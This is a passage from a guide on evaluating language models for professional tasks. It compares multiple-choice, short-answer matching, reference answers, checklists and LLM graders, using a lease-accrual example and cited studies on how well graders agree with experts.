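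This can distort a ranking more than an ordinary grader would, because the script compares only letters and a good argument can't change the mark. Dorner and colleagues' proof of reversed rankings assumes this kind of marking.

Models also write many unusable questions. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), teachers typically had to generate at least 15 questions for a data science course to get five good ones. Some of the rejected questions had no correct option, and others hinted at the answer. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models write similar wrong options, which generally differ from those that people write. A model's wrong options may therefore leave out the mistakes that accountants make.

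A language model can help check the questions, but not well enough to replace the expert. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues tested 23 models on finding violations of the 19 rules. The best model's agreement with human annotators was a kappa of 0.53 on research benchmarks and 0.33 on exams written for students.

Test results can also reveal a wrong answer key. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the key is probably wrong. A firm with only two or three models can't make these estimates reliably, but it can have an expert recheck every question that the old version of its model got right and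 the new one got wrong.

### What a score of 70 percent means

A model that knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest will, with four options, score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. For n options, the share known is:

k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 70 percent on four-option questions gives k = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60, so the model probably knew about 60 percent of the answers.

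This assumes blind guessing. If the model can always rule out two of the four options, half of its guesses will be right, and a score of 70 percent means it could answer only 40 percent of the questions without guessing. Plausible wrong options have the opposite effect. A model that always leaves out the nine months will pick $7,500 every time, so it won't have a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly. If every question the model couldn't answer had a wrong option like this, a score of 70 percent would mean it could answer 70 percent without guessing.

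With only 100 questions, the score is also imprecise. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent. Correcting for guessing divides the standard error by 0.75, which raises it to 6.1 points. If the model instead gave short answers and got 60 percent right, the standard error would be 4.9 points. The firm would need about 156 four-option questions to match the precision of 100 short-answer questions.

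Giving two versions of the model the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but often not precise enough. If the new version correctly answers 12 questions that the old one missed, but misses 7 that the old one got right, its score rises by 5 points with a standard error of 4.3. An increase of that size could easily be due to chance.

Balepur and colleagues suggest discouraging guesses by subtracting points for wrong answers and letting the model decline to answer. With four options, a penalty of a third of a point cancels the expected gain from blind guessing. A model that can answer 60 questions correctly and guesses on another 40 will get about 10 of those right and 30 wrong, gaining 10 points and losing 10. Its score is then about 60, the same as if it had declined all 40. The firm has to explain the penalty in the prompt. The firm also learns how often the model declines,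 which is useful in a profession where a confident wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know".

Using many more options also makes guessing harder. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), a model receives many questions at once and assigns each an answer from one shared pool. With 100 answers in the pool, a blind guess is right about 1 percent of the time. The researchers also delete some right answers from the pool and allow the model to choose "none". They then count how often it picks an answer when the right one is gone, and how often it chooses "none" when the right one is still there. For this to work in accounting, the pool would need many similar answers, since a model can easily rule out "straight-line basis" as the answer to a question about an amount.

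### Cues in the options

Sometimes the options alone reveal the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39 percent on MMLU, where chance is 25 percent, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10 percent. It reached 83 percent on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where chance is 50 percent.

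MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. The extra options made blind guessing less successful but evidently gave the classifier more clues to the right answer. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues found that some of them were implausible and others were also correct. A firm should therefore avoid combining an expert's right answers with a model's wrong ones, because a difference in style could reveal which answer is right.

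These figures show how a model could exploit the options, which models don't usually do to this extent. Without special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23 percent on MMLU-Pro when given only the options. A model that answers correctly without the question isn't always using a trick, either. In one *BenchMarker* example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because it has inferred that the question is about recycling, which takes some knowledge.

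The lease options also contain a cue. A model could guess that $4,875 is the answer because it is the difference between two other options, $7,875 and $3,000. The expert could replace $3,000 with $18,000, the result of mistakenly accruing every remaining payment. To find other cues, the firm can give its model the options without the questions. If the model scores well above 25 percent, an expert can rewrite the items.

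### The order of the options

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) gave four models the same questions with the options rotated, so that each option appeared in every position. They counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Choice changed, MMLU | Choice changed, school science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 6% |
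| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 55% | 30% |

Llama changed its answer on more than half of the MMLU questions. All four models are small or inexpensive, and the strongest current models probably change their answers less often. But many specialist models are also small, so a firm should check its own.

Shuffling once prevents the right answer from always appearing in the same position, but individual answers can still change with the order of the options. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy became almost equal across the four positions, yet it still changed its choice on 53 percent of the questions. A firm that wants to know which topics its model knows should ask each question in all four rotations and take the majority answer. This takes four times as many queries, but when the models reasoned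 first, it gave the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. For a stricter standard, the firm could count a question as known only if the model gets it right in every rotation.

Showing one option at a time avoids the order problem but can produce ties. When the models rated each option from 0 to 100, they often gave their highest rating to more than one. On MMLU, the tie-break decided whether the answer was correct on 5 percent of questions for Claude and 21 percent for Llama.

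### Recognising an answer and producing one

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions, both with five answer options and without options. The chatbots got 86.9 percent right with options and 70 to 71 percent without. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the first figure only to 83.6 percent, so most of the gap must have another cause. The paper points to recognition being easier than recall and to the chatbots' ability to eliminate wrong options.

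There is a similar gap for calculations. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models did better when they chose from options than when they had to compute the answer. The gap remained after a correction for chance, even though computed answers were accepted if they were within 20 percent. Some of it may reflect weak coding, because the models had to write a program to compute their answers. But options can also help a model directly, because it can work backwards from each one to see which fits.

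The answer options also give the model a second chance. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually try to solve a multiple-choice question on their own first, and reconsider if their answer isn't listed. A model that ignores both the nine months and the first payment would get $10,500 for the lease accrual, find no such option, and try again. A client who asked the same question without options would receive the wrong figure.

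*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on seeing the right answer. The researchers took 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both reason at length before answering, dropped from 93 to 84 percent and from 96 to 79 percent respectively. The other four dropped by 26 to 38 points, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from 81 to 43 percent.

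Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns instead of medical reasoning. That is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because a doctor who is fairly sure of the right treatment can pick it from a list without being certain that all the others are wrong. Models may also be biased for or against the phrase "None of the other answers". To separate these explanations, the researchers could have replaced a *wrong* option with the phrase and checked whether accuracy still fell. The study is small, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. The much smaller drops for the two reasoning models suggest that current models would do better.

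Under either explanation, a model that picks the right treatment or accrual from a list may not reject a list that lacks it, so a firm should include some questions where "none of these" is correct. It should also include some where "none of these" is wrong, or the model could score well just by choosing it whenever it appears.

### What the format leaves out

The converted lease question tells the model to use the low-value exemption, so the model only has to do the arithmetic. In the original, it also had to notice that the exemption applied, which arguably took more professional judgement.

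Multiple-choice questions can't test drafting, because the model writes only the letter of an option. They also test the weighing of evidence poorly. Under IFRS 16, for example, the length of a lease can depend on whether the tenant is "reasonably certain" to extend it, given all the relevant facts. If the options were "yes" and "no", a model could guess correctly half the time, and its answer would not show whether it had considered the right facts. Noticing omissions is even harder to test, because an option such as "the contract has no break clause" shows the model what to look for.

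A model can therefore score well on a test and still do professional work poorly. On a Polish exam for members of an appeal chamber, for example, models did well on the test but failed the written part. Balepur and colleagues note that multiple choice also differs from ordinary use. They estimate that people ask ChatGPT to evaluate or compare something in only about 7 percent of requests, while most requests are for it to produce text. They suggest having the model justify its choice, which would expose right answers reached for the wrong reasons, but a person or an automated grader would then have to mark the justification.

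### Short answers matched to a reference

A compromise between open questions and multiple choice is to remove the options but keep the reference answer. The model answers in a few words or a number, and a script or a second model only has to check whether this means the same as the reference. This method, which Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, is a narrow form of reference-guided grading.

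They compared it with other methods on hard math problems answered by Qwen2.5-7B. A rule-based program determined whether each free-form answer was correct. The table gives each method's agreement with the program's results as Scott's π, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
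| Qwen3 1.7B matches the answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the answer to the reference | 0.98 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice. The matchers and the program marked the same free answers, while the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt at each problem, and a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But chance alone would produce disagreements in both directions, and in 85 percent of them the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer.

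Judging each option separately gave an overall accuracy of about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching. But the two methods often disagreed about individual questions, so a firm that compared only the totals would wrongly think they were interchangeable.

Matching also worked on questions with answers in words. On selected questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, recent matchers agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options. The ranking of models changed noticeably between the two formats, whereas the relative patterns among the news chatbots held in both. A firm therefore can't assume that the better of two close candidates will score higher on multiple choice.

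The main drawback is that many multiple-choice questions must be discarded, because they make sense only with their options or have several acceptable answers without them. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions for these reasons, and those that remained skewed towards science and technology. A legal test might lose even more.

For the lease question, a script can do the matching, since it only has to treat "$4,875", "4875" and "USD 4,875.00" as equal. For an answer such as "the low-value exemption", a small language model is better than a similarity score based on embeddings. In Hanna and Feng's tests, when a model wrote its answers without seeing the options, accuracy fell sharply if embeddings helped match the answers to the options, and much less if a language model did the matching. The instructions should also require the matcher to fail an answer like "$4,875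 or $7,875", since a model could otherwise collect marks by listing several possibilities.

A short answer still doesn't show the working, so a right figure reached by a wrong step will pass, even though it would fail under Krumdick and colleagues' marking rule. The firm can reduce this problem by asking for both the year's expense and the accrual, so the model has to produce $7,875 and $4,875.

### Which parts of a professional test to convert

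To decide which questions to convert, the firm can have two experts answer each one separately, without options. If both give the same figure or few words, a short answer matched to a reference is enough. Multiple choice makes sense where the job itself is to choose from a fixed list, such as assigning an expense to one of the firm's accounts. If the experts disagree, or if the reasons matter as much as the conclusion, the question should stay open and go to a grader or an expert.

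By this rule, the lease accrual becomes a short-answer question, and the choice of account for the expense becomes multiple choice. The decision whether to use the exemption and the memo explaining the treatment to the client stay open-ended. The firm should report scores for each format separately. If the model gets 85 percent on short questions and 50 percent on memos, a single average would rise whenever someone added more short questions, even though the model had not improved.

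## Reference answers, checklists and explained reasoning

The client memo about the telephone lease has to stay an open-ended question, so a grader or an expert must mark it. If the firm uses a grader, it can add a reference answer, the documents behind the question, a checklist, or an instruction to reason before giving a verdict to the prompt, along with the question and the memo. What the prompt includes seems to matter more than its exact wording. When Krumdick and colleagues repeated their single grading with reworded instructions, the results hardly changed.

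### Correct references

A reference answer has to be right, but it matters much less who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues tested this on the questions where experts had marked GPT-4o's answer correct. Their five graders used several kinds of reference, including those GPT-4o answers, expert-written answers and wrong answers. People made the wrong references by editing the expert-written ones, keeping the style but changing a fact or a step so that the final answer was different.

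| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed by experts | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

The gap between the top two could be due to chance, since the margins of error are 0.06 and 0.07. The human-written references also had an advantage because the experts had marked the answers against them.

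A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none, while an unrelated one made little difference. Graders given wrong references mostly marked correct answers wrong. A grader that followed a wrong reference perfectly would mark nearly every answer wrong, and its kappa would be close to 0. The graders did slightly better than that, partly because they sometimes detected the error and overrode the reference. More often, they incorrectly reported that the answer matched the reference.

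If the firm's own reference left out the nine-month adjustment, the memo that charges $10,500 to 2023 would match it and probably pass. Mistakes like this are common in unchecked references. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were faulty. Some had the wrong final answer, while others reached the right one by invalid reasoning, which an expert who checks only the final figure would miss. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions, but the firm can't assume the same for deferred tax.

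Krumdick and colleagues conclude that experts can check a model's draft references instead of writing their own. Checking saves work only where the draft is right. GPT-4o answered about 109 of the 160 finance questions correctly, so experts would have had to write or repair references for the other 51.

The firm should also avoid using the same model to draft the references, grade the answers and supply some of the answers being graded. The graders marked their own wrong answers correct more often than other models' wrong answers. Using their own answers as references increased this bias, while using references from people reduced it.

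A good reference answer includes the working. For the lease, it lists the $10,500 a year, the nine months, the $7,875 expense and the $3,000 already paid, as well as the $4,875 accrual. The grader can then find the step where a memo went wrong, and can check a memo's steps against the reference even when its final figure is right.

### References that are too narrow

A correct reference can still mislead a grader if other answers are also acceptable. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. They used the agency officers' official answers, which cited the relevant statutes, as references. GPT-4o compared each model's answer with the official one and wrote a single character, 1 if the answer was correct and comprehensive enough and 0 otherwise.

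To check the grader, two authors marked GPT-4o's own answers by hand, referring to the official answers and the statutes.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agreed with the people on 88.3 percent of answers, with a kappa of 0.74. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader failed an answer that the people had passed. It failed 97 percent of the wrong answers but passed only 85 percent of the right ones. It gave GPT-4o a score of 62 percent where the people gave 72, a grader bias of about −10 points, even though GPT-4o was grading its own answers.

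Most of the wrongly failed answers had short official answers as references. Chae and colleagues explain that the grader treated the official text as complete and penalised answers with more detail. In one case, someone asked whether any part of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air could be left without fire detectors. The official answer pointed to an exemption for places with outside air flow, such as barns, and advised discussing the details with the local fire station. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions, including that one, but didn't mention the fire station. The grader failed this answer, although the human evaluators passed it.

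The grader's judgment was arguably reasonable. Several of the eight exemptions, such as the one for bathrooms, have nothing to do with ramps, and the answer didn't say which one applied. The two raters agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88) but weren't specialists in fire-safety law, so a fire officer might have agreed with the grader on some of the 10.8 percent.

The lease memo could have the same problem. If it correctly adds that the business could have chosen the full lease treatment, a strict grader might fail it because the reference doesn't mention this. The firm can reduce the risk by marking which parts of the reference are required and which are optional, and by stating in the prompt that correct extra detail is not an error.

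The problem is worse for summaries, because so many different ones are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had graders look for errors in summaries of news articles. Giving the grader the article raised its precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82 percent of that gain. A reference without the article did not help. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, was 0.552 with the reference alone and 0.565 with neither, where 0.5 is chance. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

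### The documents behind the question

For open-ended work, the grader often needs the source more than it needs a reference answer. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, someone wanted to know how much homeowners typically pay to build a second storey. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A grader that received only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When also given the passages, the same grader identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

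Using a more expensive grader did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three graders whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one set of tasks, the graders' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, the grader still found 98 percent as many errors as with the full text. Adding ten irrelevant documents to the source reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. For the lease memo, the firm could therefore give the grader the lease terms and the paragraphs of IFRS 16 on low-value assets instead of the whole standard. An excerpt is less suitable for finding omissions, because the firm may have cut the clause that the answer overlooked.

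A missing source can do more damage if the model revises its answers in response to the grader's criticism. On question answering, a model's answers were less accurate after it revised them using criticism from a grader that lacked the source.

The authors work at Hosho, an AI company, and these effects may differ in size on other tasks. They wrote down detailed predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set.

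### Splitting an answer into points

A checklist, which many papers call a rubric, lists separate points that an answer must contain or avoid, and the grader marks each one on its own. It can therefore show which differences matter most, unlike a reference or a source. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, stating the requirements in the prompt reduced false complaints by 3.59 per error-free answer, more than anything else they compared it with, including adding the source.

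The structured grader that Enguehard and colleagues built for contracts, LeMAJ, creates a list of points from the answer itself. It came out of interviews with four lawyers about how they review a colleague's work. They described checking an answer statement by statement against the contract, then looking for anything it had left out. LeMAJ gives the grader the contract, the question, the answer and, optionally, a reference. In a single prompt, the grader has to:

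1. split the answer into data points, each a self-contained statement;
2. tag a data point "incorrect" if it contains a factual error or an invented claim;
3. tag each remaining data point "correct" if it is relevant to the question, or "irrelevant" if it is not;
4. add a "missing" data point for each important thing the answer left out.

In one example, the question is "What are the payment terms?" and the document is a service agreement. The answer explains that payment depends on a schedule in the Statement of Services, and that invoices are due within 45 days of receipt unless the Order Form specifies otherwise. The grader produces four data points:

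| Data point | Tag |
|---|---|
| Payment depends on the schedule in the Statement of Services | Correct |
| The customer must pay an invoice within 45 days of receiving it | Correct |
| The Order Form may set different terms | Irrelevant |
| The supplier may suspend services over late payment, unless the parties are in dispute | Missing |

The scores follow from the counts:

correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2 / (2 + 0) = 1

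precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67

F1 is also 0.67, and LeMAJ uses it as the relevance score.

A lawyer can now see why the answer lost marks and disagree with a particular tag. The "irrelevant" tag could reasonably be disputed, because a client who asks about payment terms would probably want to know if the Order Form can override the 45 days. Changing that tag to "correct" would give a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and a relevance score of 0.86.

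The formulas also give every data point the same weight, which is a problem for the lease memo. Suppose its data points are the low-value exemption, the total of $21,000, the $10,500 a year, the $10,500 charged to 2023 and the $7,500 accrual. Three of the five are correct, so correctness is 0.6. If the model added five more true and relevant statements about the exemption, correctness would rise to 0.8, although the two errors would remain. Precision and recall don't count incorrect data points.

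Splitting the answers into data points helped lawyers agree on correctness. Two lawyers marked 150 answers both on a five-point scale and by tagging data points. Their agreement on correctness was 77 percent with the scale and 88 percent with the tags. Part of this increase may be because the tags leave less room for small differences, such as between "completely correct" and "mostly correct". Agreement on relevance rose only from 53 to 54 percent, so splitting the answers barely helped the lawyers agree on what a client needs to know.

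LeMAJ tracked the lawyers' ratings better than BLEU or the ready-made graders did, but its individual tags were often wrong. Enguehard and colleagues reviewed 212 of its errors. In 90, the grader was too lenient about the level of detail. It chose the wrong tag in 44, skipped a data point in 41, and split the answer differently from the lawyers in 34. The other three errors involved data points that appeared in neither the answer nor the reference.

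The team also tried the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku as the grader, first without fine-tuning and then fine-tuned on lawyers' tags. The table shows how many data points received each tag on the same set of answers.

| Who tagged | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant | Missing | Accuracy of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 901 | 24 | 362 | 857 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 791 | 41 | 347 | 785 | 76% |
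| Claude Haiku | 1,229 | 0 | 177 | 445 | 45% |
| Claude Haiku, fine-tuned | 988 | 0 | 343 | 714 | 82% |

The fine-tuned Haiku was more accurate than Sonnet overall but tagged no data points as incorrect. Only about 1 percent of the lawyers' tags were "incorrect", so a grader could miss every factual error and lose very little accuracy. The team got more "incorrect" tags by adding planted errors to the training data and combining several fine-tuned graders. A firm that fine-tunes its own grader should check the count for each tag, especially "incorrect", before trusting the overall accuracy.

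### Checklists that experts write in advance

LeMAJ relies on the grader to notice what is missing. Experts can instead decide in advance what every answer must contain. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) did this in *ExpertLongBench* for 11 kinds of long professional document, including clinical notes and summaries of court cases. Experts either wrote the checklists or helped refine established ones. The checklist for case summaries has 26 items, such as the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought, and took experts more than 10 hours to create.

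Grading then takes two steps. First, one model extracts the answer's content on each item, or writes "N/A" if it finds none. Second, GPT-4o checks whether each extract contains the content of the matching extract from an expert's reference, and vice versa.

The tested models wrote something relevant to more than 67 percent of the items, but the best average F1 score was 26.8 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. In summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, answers that covered more of the checklist tended to score lower. An answer can therefore look complete while much of its content is wrong. For the lease, the memo with $10,500 would satisfy an item such as "states the expense for 2023", so the item has to be "states that the expense for 2023 is $7,875".

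Strict matching may explain some of the low scores. An item counts towards recall only if the answer contains everything in the reference's extract, and towards precision only if the reference contains everything in the answer's extract. An answer can therefore lose a point for a correct extra detail, as happened when the short official answers on fire safety were the reference.

Ruan and colleagues report kappas of 0.81 to 0.89 for agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the comparison step, but two graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. People did check the extraction step for two of the tasks and found it more than 90 percent faithful and complete.

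A checklist can also reflect what experts in the field consider important. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues graded automatically written drilling reports, short notes on what the crew of an oil or gas well did and at what depth. In one example, the reference described running equipment for a 12¼-inch hole from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, but the model wrote 12½ inches and 6,250 to 6,350 feet. Someone outside the industry might not know how serious each difference is. The team therefore put eight weighted criteria in the prompt, drawing on instructions from expert annotators. Matching the main operation was worth 50 percent, and minor details were worth 6.25 percent.

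These instructions worked much better than a simple prompt, but only with large graders. Benzine and colleagues found that a model needed roughly 70 billion parameters or more to keep track of the rules. Smaller models misapplied the weights, so for them the detailed prompt added noise. The 7-billion-parameter grader discussed earlier could do well with a good reference, but it only had to give one verdict on correctness. *DTScribe* (2026), which describes a system for writing technical reports, similarly suggests that its own results were disappointing because models may be better at checking one statement against a text than at combining several criteria into a score. A firm with a small grader could therefore try a separate prompt for each item, though this would take more queries.

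Benzine and colleagues also recommend doing the arithmetic outside the grading model. The model marks each criterion, and an ordinary program adds up the weighted marks. The program can also handle exceptions reliably, such as by dividing the total by 93.75 instead of 100 when a criterion worth 6.25 percent doesn't apply to an answer.

For the lease memo, the firm's checklist might look like this:

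| Item | Critical? | Memo that charges $10,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the low-value exemption | No | Met |
| Spreads $21,000 evenly over two years | No | Met |
| Gives an expense of $7,875 for 2023 | Yes | Not met |
| Subtracts the $3,000 already paid to find the accrual | No | Met |
| Gives an accrual of $4,875 | Yes | Not met |

The memo meets three of the five items, but the program fails it because one of the items it misses is critical. The fourth item shows that the accrual is wrong only because the expense is, so the firm has only one mistake to fix. The checklist also needs a rule for answers that its author didn't expect. If a memo uses the full lease treatment, which IFRS 16 also allows, the program should send it to an expert instead of failing it on every item.

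### Whether smaller questions help graders find errors

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well graders detect planted errors in the work of research agents, which are models that search for information and write long reports. They took records of agents' work and finished reports, and had a language model introduce one specific flaw into each, such as an omitted piece of evidence. Two trained annotators checked the edits. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs of original and altered versions, and a grader succeeds if it gives the original the higher score.

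The best success rates were 45.7 percent for flaws in the agent's reasoning, 54.5 percent for flaws in its use of tools and 47.5 percent for flaws in the final report. These rates are poor, but they don't mean that the graders did worse than chance, because a tie counts as a failure and a grader that overlooks the flaw will often give both versions the same score.

The graders found more flaws when they worked through a text in small parts. The table shows success rates on final reports when the grader gave one overall score and when it gave separate scores for qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy.

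| Grader | Whole report, one score | Whole report, separate scores | By passage, one score | By passage, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 38% | 35% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 33% | 23% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 40% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 15% | 25% | 34% |

All four graders did better when they graded each passage instead of the whole report, and when they scored several qualities instead of giving one overall score. With both changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than four times as many flaws. The best combination still missed more than 40 percent of the flaws.

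Separate scores were less useful for the agents' step-by-step records. They reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 34 to 21 percent when it graded individual steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker graders struggle to follow a long record and score several qualities at once. Something similar happened to the small models with drilling reports.

The graders were better at detecting that a report had drifted off topic when they read all of it than when they graded it in parts. A checklist for a long memo should therefore include at least one item about the whole document, such as whether it answers the client's question.

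### Asking the model to show its work

"Explained reasoning" can mean that the model under test shows its steps or that the grader reasons before it gives a score. The instructions for each go in different prompts and solve different problems.

If the small accounting model shows its steps, the grader can check each one against the reference and catch a correct figure that came from a wrong method. An expert reviewing the verdict can also find the mistake faster. But the extra text can also mislead the grader, and graders sometimes pass wrong answers even to questions they can answer correctly themselves. The steps also don't prove how the model got its figure, since it can write a plausible derivation for a number it got another way.

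Asking a language model for steps can change its answer, because models often calculate more accurately when they write out the working. The firm should test its model with the instructions it will use for clients. If clients will get a short answer without working, a test that asks for working may give too high a score.

### Asking the grader to reason first

A language model writes its output in order, so reasoning can affect the score only if the grader writes it before the score. An early test by Zheng and colleagues, in 2023, suggested that reasoning first helps. They gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten MT-Bench maths questions, in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when it solved the problem separately, without seeing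 the answers, and then received its own solution as a reference.

The difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but there is a good reason to have the grader solve the problem before it sees the answers. When GPT-4 could see the answers while solving the problem, it often repeated their mistakes. For the lease memo, the firm would run the grader twice, first with only the question and then with the question, the memo and its own solution. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own solutions improved its grading only on questions it had answered correctly, so a checked reference answer is still better.

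Results from newer graders are more mixed. In REFLECT, reasoning before scoring helped most when stronger graders marked final reports with a separate score for each quality. Its effect was inconsistent when they had to follow an agent's work over many steps. The most accurate setups compared two versions directly and reasoned first, but were also among the more expensive. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a study of graders' accuracy, efficiency and robustness, favours reasoning.

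Reasoning can't replace knowledge that the grader lacks. All the graders in *No Free Labels* could reason before giving a verdict, but without a correct reference they still graded poorly on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. If a grader doesn't know that the lease expense covers only nine months, more reasoning may just produce a longer argument for $10,500.

Requiring evidence can make the grader's reasoning easier to check. Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and told the grader to cite one for every complaint. False complaints fell modestly, from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, about 14 percent. The citations also save time because an expert can go straight to the cited sentence and see whether it supports the complaint.

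### Good explanations of doubtful marks

A grader's explanation can be accurate in every detail and still not justify the mark. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had examiners and language models mark the same essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, the official marking rules, a reference answer and the candidate's essay.

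One answer, labelled C1, was about the authority of a company's directors and the rights of outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. The candidate reached the right conclusion but argued only from section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code. The decisive rule is an exception in section 1023/1, which the candidate didn't mention. The marks out of 10 were:

| Who marked | Mark |
|---|---|
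| Examiner A | 1 |
| Examiner B | 7 |
| Examiner C | 8 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 |

Under the marking rules, an answer with the right conclusion gets 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The rules don't specify which category applies when the decisive section is missing. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable, the other two examiners treated it as good, and the three graders treated it as acceptable.

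All three graders named section 1023/1 in their justifications. Each justification points to a real omission but doesn't explain why it should lower the mark by about four points, when the same omission is compatible with a 1 and with an 8. Someone who read only one justification would probably still find it convincing, because the omission is real and the mark is moderate. The graders' agreement doesn't justify the size of the deduction either, since they could share a habit of choosing a middle category when the rules are unclear.

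The justification may not have influenced the mark. Akarajaradwong and colleagues asked for a category, a mark and a justification, with no instruction to reason first. If a grader wrote them in that order, it chose the mark before writing the justification. Some models reason privately before they write an answer, but the visible justification may not match that reasoning.

To test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a mark, the firm can change only what the grader cited and have it mark the answer again. For C1, the firm would add a correct reference to section 1023/1. If the mark doesn't rise, the omission probably wasn't the reason for the low mark. The firm should also try adding a reference to an irrelevant section, because a grader might raise the mark for any extra citation. For the lease memo, it could correct only the expense and the accrual and see whether the verdict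 changes from "Incorrect" to "Correct".

If adding the right citation raised the mark for C1 and adding the irrelevant one did not, this would show only that the omission affected the grader's mark, not how many points to deduct for it. The examiners would have to agree on the deduction and add it to the marking rules. Until they do, neither a longer explanation nor a stronger grader can supply the right mark.

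## How closely graders match experts in medicine, law and other professions

A grader's agreement with experts is hard to judge without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. If two accountants reach the same verdict on only 75 percent of client memos, no grader can agree with both of them 95 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often treat the experts' agreement rate as an upper limit and accept a grader that gets close to it.

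### Dietitians and psychologists

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of practising professionals in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists picked the better answer to questions in their own field, as did ten lay people per field. GPT-4 did the same with two prompts, an ordinary one and one telling it to act as an expert.

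| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Grader acting as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
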